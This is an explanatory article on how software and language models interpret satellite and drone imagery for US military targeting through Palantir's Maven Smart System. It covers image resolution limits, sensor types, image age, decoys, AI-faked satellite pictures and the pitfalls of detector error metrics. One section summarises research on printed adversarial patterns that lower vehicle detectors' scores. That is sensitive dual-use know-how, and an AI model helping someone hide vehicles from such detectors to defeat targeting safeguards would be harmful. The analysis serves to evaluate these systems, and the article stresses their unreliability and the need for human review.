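# AI interpretation of satellite and overhead imagery for military targeting

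## How an overhead image reaches a strike decision

Overhead imagery means pictures of the ground from satellites, aircraft or drones, including video and radar images. Since 2017 the US military has paid for software that searches this imagery for vehicles and other objects of military interest. More recently it has added language models, which comment on the results and suggest what to do about them. The main platform for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds.

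Suppose that a satellite image shows a dozen tanker trucks parked beside a road. Software draws a box around each one. Another program groups the boxes and, because a front line is a few kilometres away, labels the group a possible military refuelling point. An officer then sees a short list of options: keep watching, send a drone for a closer look, or strike with a named weapon. The boxes would look the same whether the trucks were carrying diesel for an armoured brigade or belonged to a haulage firm whose drivers had stopped to eat.

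### The steps and what passes between them

| Step | What happens in the tanker example | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite photographs the road | An image with a time and a place |
| Detection | Software marks twelve objects | Twelve detections, each with a position, a class label and a confidence score |
| Interpretation | Software or an analyst explains the group | A claim in words, such as "military refuelling point" |
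| Recommendation | Software proposes responses and ranks them | One or more courses of action |
| Human decision | A commander accepts, changes or rejects the proposal | An order, or nothing |
| Strike | A unit attacks the trucks | A place to look at again |
| Assessment | Analysts compare new images with the old ones | A damage report, which may start the sequence again |

Most of the information in an image is lost early in the process. The image shows the road surface, shadows, nearby buildings and everything else in view, but the software reduces it to a list of twelve detections. The interpretation then reduces that list to one sentence. An officer who reads only that sentence cannot tell whether the software marked twelve trucks or eleven trucks and a shed. The officer can usually check the original image, but has to choose to do so.

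*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers rehearsing a similar sequence in Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Participants find potential targets, identify them, locate them, filter them down to the lawful and valid ones, set priorities, assign targets to firing units and fire. Probasco lists the legal filter as a separate step. In the tanker example, it is part of the human decision, but by then the software has already selected and labelled the objects the commander sees.

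### The software involved

A detector is a computer-vision model that marks objects in an image and gives each a score and a class from a fixed set. Its developers train it on images in which people have outlined the trucks, ships or aircraft, and adjust it until its outlines match the human ones. On the Maven screen, each detection appears inside a yellow box over the satellite image or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If "tanker truck" is one of the classes, a detector can mark twelve of them, with an error rate that testers can measure, but it can't determine whether the drivers are taking a break.

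A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Its training data includes web pages, books and computer code, so it has no fixed set of classes. An analyst can show it an image of a road and ask why there are tankers on it. The model will give a fluent explanation, which may go well beyond what the image shows.

An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls other software. Given the same question, it might run a detector over the image, receive a count of twelve tanker trucks, query a map database for the nearest fuel depot, and then write a paragraph for the analyst. A tool observation is any information about the ground that one of these tools returns, such as a count, a class, or an area. An agent may never process the image itself, in which case its paragraph rests entirely on tool observations. Palantir supplies agents for Maven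 through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which an outside system's detections went into Maven and users then asked an agent about them in ordinary English.

It is unclear from public accounts what the language models in Maven receive. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described models that take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time; CSIS takes his account from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report of October 2026 reposted by MyJoyOnline, cites sources who said that satellite imagery and drone footage were organised in Maven and then fed into language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. The two accounts may describe different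 tools. The difference matters for the tankers because a model that receives only the list of detections will carry over a wrong label, which a model with access to the image can at least flag.

### From a truck to a lawful target

Detecting an object means marking that something is there, while classifying it means naming its type, such as a tanker truck rather than a bus. Both tasks depend on what the object looks like and are often possible with a good enough image.

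Identifying a lawful target requires knowing who controls the trucks, what they carry and for whom, who is standing near them, and whether the law permits an attack on them now. A detector could be right about all twelve tankers without providing any of this information. The US military uses the term "positive identification" for reasonable certainty that an object is a lawful target.

Officials tend to run the stages together when they describe them. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a few mouse clicks turn something on the map into a detection. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that he then summed up the sequence as going from "identifying the target" to a course of action to acting on it. Demonstrations leave things out, so this one isn't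 evidence that US forces skip the legal filter, but Stanley used the word "target" before anyone had mentioned the facts that would justify it.

### Why the Pentagon wanted automation

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some cameras ran around the clock with nobody reviewing the footage. The people who did watch were also unreliable. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," Stanley said of people who stared at a screen for 16 hours a day. Software was first meant to "tip and cue", which means flagging a moment or a place so that a person or another sensor could look there.

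Satellites widen the gap between the number of images collected and the number of analysts available to review them. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, a company that sells satellite images, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. This estimate should be treated with some caution because it comes from a seller of imagery, has no published method, and assumes that someone must look at every image, including those of empty desert and open sea. Even a tenth of that number would be about 3,000 analysts for one company's satellites, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's.

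Another complaint was that analysts had to use separate systems with incompatible formats, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that gathering the data took 97 percent of the time, leaving 3 percent for analysis. A further complaint was that those who found a target could not readily see which aircraft or guns could reach it. The Maven Smart System addresses both problems by putting the data on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, by Manson's count.

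These later additions turned an aid for tired analysts into a system for faster strikes, and the published measures of its success mostly concern speed. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting rather than by software milestones. Probasco found that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. That is a remarkable reduction in staff, though the comparison is between exercises against practice targets and an actual war. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but the figures it reports cover speed and staffing, not how often the decisions were right.

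Army leaders have set a goal of a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, repeated the goal in a speech that MeriTalk (2025) reported. If a cell of 20 shared that work equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Project Maven from 2017 to late 2026

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work signed a memo creating an "Algorithmic Warfare" team and put Cukor in charge. The project first worked on video from drones and other surveillance aircraft. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested its role in military AI. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies contributing to the Scarlet Dragon work, which ran in 90-day cycles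 of development, testing and feedback. In one cycle, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers reworked it.

Maven is the wider programme, which includes the detectors. Maven Smart System is the platform that displays their output alongside other data. Around 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. NGA also began accrediting AI models for imagery work, and by May 2025 it had accredited two, one of them from its own Maven programme.

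Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year, $480 million contract that took the Maven platform from prototype to thousands of users in five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

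Language models came into use during the same period. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, those gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but both figures come from this one official, and CSIS repeats them without explaining what the official was timing.

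On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. His memo also moved oversight of the platform from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Commenting on the change in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said it would be "a big deal" to shift from a platform that generates targets for people to review to one from which commanders run the attack itself. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), published eight days before the deadline, mentioned the order but did not report that it had been completed.

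By then the Pentagon was also changing the language model. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of Claude, because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. Both accounts can be right only if the remaining use ran outside Maven.

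The department has since confirmed to MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's AI (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they like better than Claude, and xAI's Grok, which they find much faster, but neither claim is about accuracy. A new model may interpret the same twelve tankers differently, so whatever the Pentagon had learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to it.

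The number of Maven users keeps rising. NGA reported more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, and attributed much of the rise to the war with Iran. Many of these users do not work on strikes. Stanley has described new uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026), and he says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). The Marine Corps files its routine situation reports through a Maven application, and since 1 October 2026 a new licence has given all its commands access to the platform (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

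NATO bought Palantir's Maven system for its European military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to a Reuters report relayed in TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled out a purchase in April because he found it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, replies that customers can run Maven without any Palantir staff, and that neither the company nor the US government can switch it off remotely.

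## What an image shows of a vehicle and what it hides

Software can mark a vehicle as a tanker only if the image has enough detail for the vehicle to look like one. The amount of detail depends on the sensor, its distance from the ground, the weather and the time of day. No image shows everything about a truck, and an opponent can hide or fake some of what an image would show.

### How many pixels a tanker covers

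Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a ground sample distance of 30 cm, a tanker truck 12 m long and 2.5 m wide covers about 40 by 8 pixels, which is enough to show an outline and a cab. At 3 m, it covers about 4 by 1, and each of those pixels blends truck with road because the truck is narrower than a pixel. At 10 m, the truck falls roughly within one pixel and fills only about a quarter of it.

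The sharpest widely sold satellite images have pixels of about 30 cm. *Soft-labeling Strategies for Rapid Sub-Typing* (2022) used such images from the WorldView-3 satellite and put an ordinary car at roughly 20 by 5 pixels. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) found that software could not detect parked vehicles in images with 3 m pixels. It could find some moving ones, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving truck leaves a coloured smear. Even then, the software scored only 0.49 for trucks and 0.28 for cars on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses. Its total counts still came within 15 percent of the truth. False alarms and misses can cancel out, so an accurate count doesn't mean that the individual detections are right.

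In an image with 3 m pixels, twelve tanker trucks parked side by side with 2 m gaps would form a block about 17 by 4 pixels. An analyst might notice the block but could not count the trucks, since each gap is narrower than a pixel.

*On Learning Vehicle Detection in Satellite Video* (2020) measured the effect of size by shrinking aerial video until the vehicles went from 18 by 9 pixels to 3.6 by 1.8. In one test area the detector's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.20. Giving the detector several frames at once improved the results, because movement reveals a vehicle that is too small to recognise by shape.

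### What analysts can tell at each grade of image

Analysts grade images from 0 to 9 on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, or NIIRS, which dates from the early 1970s. *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997) explains that physical measures such as resolution had been poor predictors of what people could learn from an image. Haze or blur can make one image much less useful than another with the same 30 cm resolution.

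Each level consists of tasks that an analyst could perform on an image of that quality. The IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, the US manual for applying the scale to civilian subjects, defines the verbs used in these tasks. To "detect" an object is to determine from its general shape and surroundings that it is present. To "identify" an object is to name its type from detail in the image, without help from other sources. By this definition, an analyst who calls a truck a fuel tanker because it is near a depot has not identified it.

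The table below lists the tasks involving road vehicles and people in visible light. The distances come from IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022). The tasks come from the guide and from FAS's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, a copy of the scales hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Decimals are finer ratings from tests with analysts, and the guide warns against reading much into differences of 0.1 or 0.2.

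| Level | Ground resolved distance | What an analyst could do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 to 4.5 m | Detect a tractor-trailer (3.3) or a car (3.7) |
| 4 | 1.2 to 2.5 m | Name wheeled vehicles by general type when they stand in a group; tell whether a truck's cab sits over its engine (4.7) |
| 5 | 0.75 to 1.2 m | Tell a livestock trailer from a box trailer (5.8) |
| 6 | 0.40 to 0.75 m | Make out the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck; detect a person who is not in a group (6.2) |
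| 7 | 0.20 to 0.40 m | Make out a person's arms and legs (7.3) |
| 8 | 0.10 to 0.20 m | Make out a truck's windscreen wipers |
| 9 | under 0.10 m | Read a truck's registration number |

Ground resolved distance is the smallest separation at which two objects can be told apart. It is larger than ground sample distance because showing a gap takes at least two pixels. An image with 30 cm pixels therefore resolves about 60 cm at best, which falls in level 6. An image with 3 m pixels resolves about 6 m, which falls in level 2. No level 2 task involves a road vehicle, which fits the failure to detect parked vehicles at 3 m.

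The scale has no task for identifying tanker trucks. The closest is telling a livestock trailer from a box trailer, rated 5.8, and a tanker's rounded body is probably about as distinctive as a livestock trailer's slats. If so, a good 30 cm image is just sharp enough to show that the trucks are tankers. It can barely show a person standing alone, so an analyst can't use it to count the people gathered beside the trucks.

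A second rule of thumb requires finer resolution. It is based on how many of the narrowest pairs of light and dark lines the image can resolve would fit across a vehicle's narrow side. According to Leachtenauer, who wrote several of the papers behind NIIRS, a viewer needs about 1 pair to detect a military vehicle, 4 to tell a truck from a tank or an armoured personnel carrier, and 6.4 to name the model. Each pair takes at least two pixels, so for a truck 2.5 m wide, pixels can be no larger than about 1.25 m to detect it, 31 cm to recognise it as a truck and 20 cm to name the model.

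Viewers succeed about half the time at these values. To succeed 90 percent of the time, they need between 1.75 and 3.56 times as many pairs, depending on the formula. Recognising the truck would then take pixels of between 9 and 18 cm, smaller than the 30 cm pixels in the images that satellite companies sell.

Neither rule measures how well software interprets an image. NIIRS ratings also depend partly on the analyst's judgement. According to the guide, analysts should imagine the listed objects when an image contains none of them, and two analysts will sometimes grade the same image differently.

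### Optical, infrared, radar and drone images

An optical camera records reflected sunlight, and a thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes. Drone video usually comes from an optical or thermal camera and adds movement and a closer view.

| | Optical | Thermal infrared | Radar (SAR) | Drone video |
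|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it records of a truck | Shape, shadow and often colour | A warm engine, or a tank warmer or cooler than the road | Strong echoes from metal edges and corners | Shape or heat, plus movement and people's actions |
| Night | Little or nothing without lights | Works | Works | Works with a thermal camera |
| Cloud | Blocks the view | Blocks the view | Lets the pulses through | Blocks the view unless the drone flies below it |
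| Foliage | Hides the truck | Hides most of the heat | Stops short wavelengths; longer ones get through in part but give coarser images | Hides the truck until it moves into the open |
| Viewing angle | A view from overhead shows the roof; a slanted one shows the side, but buildings may block it | As for optical | A small turn of the truck can change the echo | The drone can circle |

A round tank's shadow may reveal its shape, but a building's shadow can hide a dark truck. *Vehicle detection and counting from VHR satellite images* (2019) reports that even people could hardly make out dark vehicles in some parts of its images. Weather can also make vehicles harder to detect, even when cloud doesn't completely block the view. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light to aerial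 pictures. Their detector's mean average precision, a benchmark score for how accurately it finds and boxes objects, fell from 56 percent to 34 percent.

Radar works in conditions where a camera doesn't, but it is much worse at showing what kind of truck is there. An analyst can tell where the cab sits on a truck at level 4.7 of the visible-light scale, but the IRARS Committee places the same task at level 9 of its radar scale. Radar also misplaces moving vehicles, because the processing is designed for a stationary scene. A truck driving towards or away from the satellite can appear hundreds of metres from its road.

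Two of the easier tasks involve sites that the analyst already knows are military. At level 4 on the radar scale, an analyst can detect individual vehicles in a row "at a known motor pool", and at level 4 on the infrared scale, an analyst can detect warm vehicles "in garrison". An analyst looking at twelve tankers beside an ordinary road doesn't have that context.

An opponent can also interfere with a radar satellite by transmitting on its frequency, which leaves bright streaks across the image. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites a 2023 report of strange electromagnetic interference over Russian-occupied Crimea. Such interference hides what lies beneath it, but the other side can infer that something there may be worth protecting.

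Video is often the best way to learn more about a parked truck, since it can show a driver climbing out or a hose running to another vehicle. But a drone has to be overhead at the right moment, watching a small area, where air defences may threaten it. The original NIIRS covers only still images. Irvine, O'Brien and colleagues argued in *Perceived Interpretability of Motion Imagery* that video would benefit from its own standard measures, and the US Motion Imagery Standards Board has since published a video version of the scale.

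### How old the picture is

A truck moving at 60 km/h is 30 km away after half an hour. If nobody knows which way it went, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers only about 80 square kilometres.

Several delays add up before anyone acts on a satellite image. Someone has to request it, and the satellite has to pass over the place and send the data to a ground station. The data then goes through processing, delivery and detection, and a person reads the result. The steps after the pass can take minutes to hours, depending on the ground stations and the customer's priority.

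A vehicle can travel far between one satellite picture and the next. Planet Labs, an American company with a large fleet of small satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day at a resolution of roughly 3 m. A truck averaging 60 km/h could drive 1,440 km between two such pictures. Operators with sharper cameras can photograph a chosen place several times a day by combining satellites. But even fifteen evenly spaced passes a day over the same road would leave gaps of 96 minutes, and most places are usually photographed less often than that.

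Parked tankers avoid the problem only while they stay parked. If the drivers stopped for an hour's lunch and the image is two hours old, the trucks have gone. A second image could show twelve trucks in the same place and appear to confirm the first, even if they were different trucks. People come and go even faster. Site records also go out of date, but over years. A drone can cut the delay to seconds, which is one reason a commander might send one before approving a strike on the tankers.

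The public waits much longer for images. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. Vantor, formerly Maxar, blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies denied acting on government orders. These limits affect journalists and researchers who want to check what a strike hit, but they don't show how quickly the US military gets its own images.

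### What no pixel shows

The tankers' shape matters less than what they carry, who owns them, who is driving them and why they are there.

A tank for diesel can look the same from above as one for water or milk. In good conditions, though, a thermal camera may show how full a tank is, because liquid warms and cools more slowly than air. Specialised military vehicles can also have fittings that reveal their load. For example, FAS lists level 8 on the infrared scale as enough to distinguish a rocket-fuel transporter from an oxidiser transporter by the fittings on the front of the trailer. The IRARS Committee rates the reading of hazard labels on crates and barrels at 8.1. A low drone might therefore read a fuel label on a tanker's side, although the label would not show whether the fuel was for battle tanks or for a hospital's generators.

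A vehicle's owner, driver and purpose are even harder to determine from an image. Reading a registration number requires a level 9 image, and finding the owner then requires a database. The owner may also have hired the truck out. An army can pay civilian drivers, and a soldier can drive without a uniform. The image doesn't show a contract, an order or a destination. Several images over time may show the trucks returning to an army base, which is better evidence of purpose than a single image can give. The purpose is still an inference, though, because a haulage firm that delivers food to the base would leave the same pattern.

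### Camouflage, decoys and printed patterns

Armies use camouflage to hide real vehicles and decoys to imitate them. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used dummy weapons to draw fire. A sensor that records several bands of light can sometimes tell netting from leaves that look the same to the eye. On the multispectral scale, FAS puts detecting a net large enough to cover a tank at level 6, and telling a real tank from a three-dimensional decoy at level 7.

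Telling a decoy from a real vehicle is thus the harder problem, and an image with 60 cm resolution is too coarse for it. Satellites also tend to record colour bands more coarsely than black-and-white images. Heat and radar echoes offer further clues, since a cheap dummy has no warm engine and may reflect radar differently from a real vehicle, although better decoys copy those features too.

A newer kind of deception is meant to fool software. Researchers design patterns that lower a detector's score for a vehicle when printed and placed on or beside it. In digital tests, Woo and Lee pasted such patterns into aerial images, and their detector's mean average precision fell from 56 percent to between 6 and 11 percent, depending on where they placed the pattern.

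Much of that drop did not depend on the optimised design. Random patterns of the same size cut the score to between 20 and 40 percent. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised design, but for patterns on the vehicle's roof, a random one accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, so covering part of the roof with almost anything did most of the harm.

The researchers then photographed real cars with printed patterns, both from a building about 40 m high and from a drone at about 60 m. The detector kept anywhere from 20 to 75 percent of its average score. This measure compares frames with a pattern to frames without one, so it can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of any printed sheet. The detector was an older model, YOLOv3, and the researchers had complete knowledge of how it worked, which an opponent of a secret military system would normally lack.

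*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterns meant to hide vehicles from AI models and compared every result with that of a plain object of the same size. In simulation, the patterns made four detectors miss at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than the plain object did. They worked much better on some segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against one such model, with the camera pointing nearly straight down, the success rate fell from 69 percent at altitudes of 19 to 30 m to under 4 percent at 50 to 63 m. Fine texture blurs as the camera rises. Each pixel in the study's images covered about 6 cm of ground, five times finer than in the best commercial satellite images, so the patterns would probably do even less from orbit.

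They also printed a pattern and photographed it on model cars at distances scaled to match the simulation. None of 21 attempts within the simulated range of altitudes fooled the detector. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13 percent, and model cars are a poor substitute for real trucks outdoors. Earlier field studies disagree. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues found in 2022 that patches that worked on a computer also worked on and near real cars. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) concluded that such attacks were much harder than previous work had suggested. On balance, printed patterns seem to be a minor threat to detection from satellites and a more serious one to detection from low-flying drones.

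Some software defences look for a suspicious patch and blur it or paint over it. Shrestha and colleagues tested none of them, but they suspect that printable designs, which have less fine texture, may be harder for these defences to spot than the usual patterns. A simpler safeguard is to have a person look at the original image, because a strange printed sheet on a truck roof is often obvious to the eye. This works only if something draws the person's attention to a truck that the software missed.

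### Altered and invented satellite pictures

Generative AI has made it easy to fake satellite images. Early in the 2026 war, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images that it said showed a destroyed US radar in Qatar. Chopra (2026) reported in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the post used an AI-altered Google Earth picture of a US base in Bahrain from the year before. Researchers noticed that a row of cars stood in identical positions in the real and altered pictures. The newspaper's claim was partly true, however. Drawing on a Financial Times analysis, Hindustan Times reported in *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* that genuine Planet Labs images did show damage to the US radar system.

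Another fake image was propaganda meant to show that US and Israeli jets had bombed a decoy in Iran, the painted outline of an aircraft, while the real planes were elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and the news agency AFP found an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their pictures. Chopra notes that faked satellite images also followed the fighting in Ukraine and the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan.

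On 28 February the Chinese start-up MizarVision posted a colour image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. Vantor recognised it as its own picture from that day, taken by a satellite that records only in black and white. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* quotes a Vantor director as saying that someone had coloured it with AI. The image showed a real fire in invented colours. If someone did the same to an image of the twelve tankers, an analyst might mistake an invented green for army paint.

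All of these fakes circulated in public, and none of the reports describes one reaching a military targeting system. The US military gets much of its imagery from its own satellites or directly from companies under contract, so a forger would have to break into that supply. The risk is greater where analysts use social media or other open sources, such as when they assess damage from a strike.

Checking where an image came from is the main defence against forged images. Established operators deliver each image with a record of the sensor, time, place and everyone who handled it. An investigator can also use the satellite's orbit to check whether it was overhead at the claimed time, though a careful forger could pick a time when it was.

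A second image is stronger evidence. In January Vantor debunked a picture said to show the airport in Niamey, Niger, on fire by comparing it with its own image from the same day, and found that the picture showed a different airport. To check a picture of moving trucks, though, the second image would have to come from almost the same moment. Outside researchers also have fewer images to compare when satellite operators delay or block releases, as they did during the Iran war.

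Software for detecting AI-generated images is less dependable than its test scores may suggest. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, built a set of 18,410 real and fake overhead images, including some made by copying objects such as cars and planes into real scenes. Detectors trained on much larger but cruder collections did far worse on these images, because they had learned the quirks of a few image generators. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained its detectors on about 134,000 images from two of those older collections, each with fakes from a single family of generator and real images from a single source. High scores on such data are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle images from a new generator.

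## How software detects vehicles and how often it errs

Test scores for vehicle detectors can mislead because developers often test on images that closely resemble their training data. The scores also leave out much of what an officer would want to know, such as how many of the software's detections are wrong.

### From an image to a list of boxes

A satellite image that covers 10 km by 10 km with 30 cm pixels is about 33,000 pixels wide, which is too large for most detectors to process at once. Software first cuts it into tiles, for example 1,000 pixels wide. Neighbouring tiles overlap because otherwise a tanker truck's cab could fall in one tile and its tank in the next. A tanker truck is about 40 pixels long, so an overlap of 100 pixels keeps every truck whole in at least one tile. This produces about 1,400 tiles.

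A neural network then processes each tile. Its early layers respond to edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a cab joined to a long cylinder. At thousands of positions in the tile, the network estimates whether an object is present and where its boundaries are. Some detectors do this in a single pass, while others first pick out likely regions and then examine each more closely, which usually takes longer.

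For each candidate box, the network scores every class in its fixed set, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A box might score 0.81 for "tanker truck" and 0.12 for "cargo truck". If the developers did not include a class for concrete mixers, the network can only give a mixer one of its existing labels or treat it as background.

The network usually puts several boxes on the same truck, and a truck in the overlap between two tiles appears twice. To remove the duplicates, software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount. Engineers measure overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so identical boxes have an overlap of 1 and separate boxes have an overlap of 0.

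Removing duplicates can also delete real trucks. Suppose the twelve tankers are parked side by side, 2 m apart, at 45 degrees to the edges of the image. An upright box around one truck is about 10 m square, and the truck fills less than a third of it. The boxes of neighbouring trucks overlap by 0.31. If the software deletes boxes that overlap by more than 0.3, it will keep only four to six trucks, depending on which boxes have the highest scores. Many detectors for overhead imagery therefore use rotated boxes, which align with the vehicle. In this example, rotated boxes would not overlap.

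In the last step, the software drops every detection that scores below a threshold the developer or user sets. With a threshold of 0.5, the list might contain all twelve trucks and a shed. With a threshold of 0.9, it might contain nine trucks and no shed, and nothing on the screen would show that the software had initially detected the other three trucks.

### How testers count errors

Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it reports. At the lower threshold above, 12 of the detector's 13 reports are correct, so its precision is 92 percent, and its recall is 100 percent. At the higher threshold, precision rises to 100 percent and recall falls to 75 percent.

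Testers check a detection by comparing its box with one that a person drew. Many benchmarks require an overlap of at least 0.5, which is hard to meet for small objects. For example, if a truck's true box is 40 by 8 pixels and the software draws a box of the same size three pixels (90 cm on the ground) too far to one side, the overlap is only 0.45. The test then counts both a false alarm and a miss, even though an analyst could easily find the truck from the software's box.

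Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Suppose an image contains four trucks and a detector marks four objects. In order of score, the first, second and fourth objects are trucks and the third is a shed, so the detector misses one truck. Precision is 1 at the first truck, 1 at the second truck and 3/4 at the third truck. Adding these values, with zero for the missed truck, and dividing by the four real trucks gives an average precision of 0.69. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all the classes in the test.

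Mean average precision is useful for ranking detectors, but a user can't work out from it how many false alarms will appear at a chosen threshold. A score of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of the detections are right. Some benchmarks also average over several stricter overlap requirements, which lowers the score of the same detector on the same images.

A confidence score is even easier to misread. Developers call a detector calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. Neural networks often give scores that are too high, but developers can correct them by comparing the scores with results on labelled images. The correction is reliable only for images similar to those, so a detector calibrated on dry roads in summer may be badly overconfident in snow.

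If a detector is perfectly calibrated, nine in ten of the boxes it labels "tanker truck" with a confidence of 0.9 contain a tanker truck. The score doesn't measure whether the truck is a lawful target. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. An officer who sees a 0.9 may therefore have no official guidance on what it permits.

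### Why most reports of a rare object can be wrong

Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which are military fuel tankers. A detector with 90 percent recall reports 18 of the tankers. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also wrongly reports about 100 of the other 9,980 vehicles. The officer receives about 118 reports, of which 18 are correct, so precision is about 15 percent despite the high recall and low false-alarm rate.

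The result follows from the base rate, which is how common the object being searched for is among everything that could be mistaken for it. Here, only 1 vehicle in 500 is a military fuel tanker, so even a small error rate on the other 499 produces more false reports than correct ones.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The figures below are invented to show this pattern, except for the second row, which repeats the example above.

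| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real tankers reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 3% | 19 | 299 | 6% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.02% | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The best threshold depends on how the reports are used. A commander might accept 100 false alarms to avoid missing two tankers if each report only leads to a second look by a drone. If a report could lead directly to a strike, even the last row's error rate, one wrong report in six, is alarming.

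At an army depot where 200 of 1,000 vehicles are military fuel tankers, the same detector would report 180 of the tankers along with 8 false alarms, for a precision of 96 percent. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but a buyer could learn almost nothing from it about how the software performs on an ordinary road.

"Accuracy" can be more misleading still. Among the 10,000 vehicles, software that never reported a single tanker would classify 99.8 percent of them correctly.

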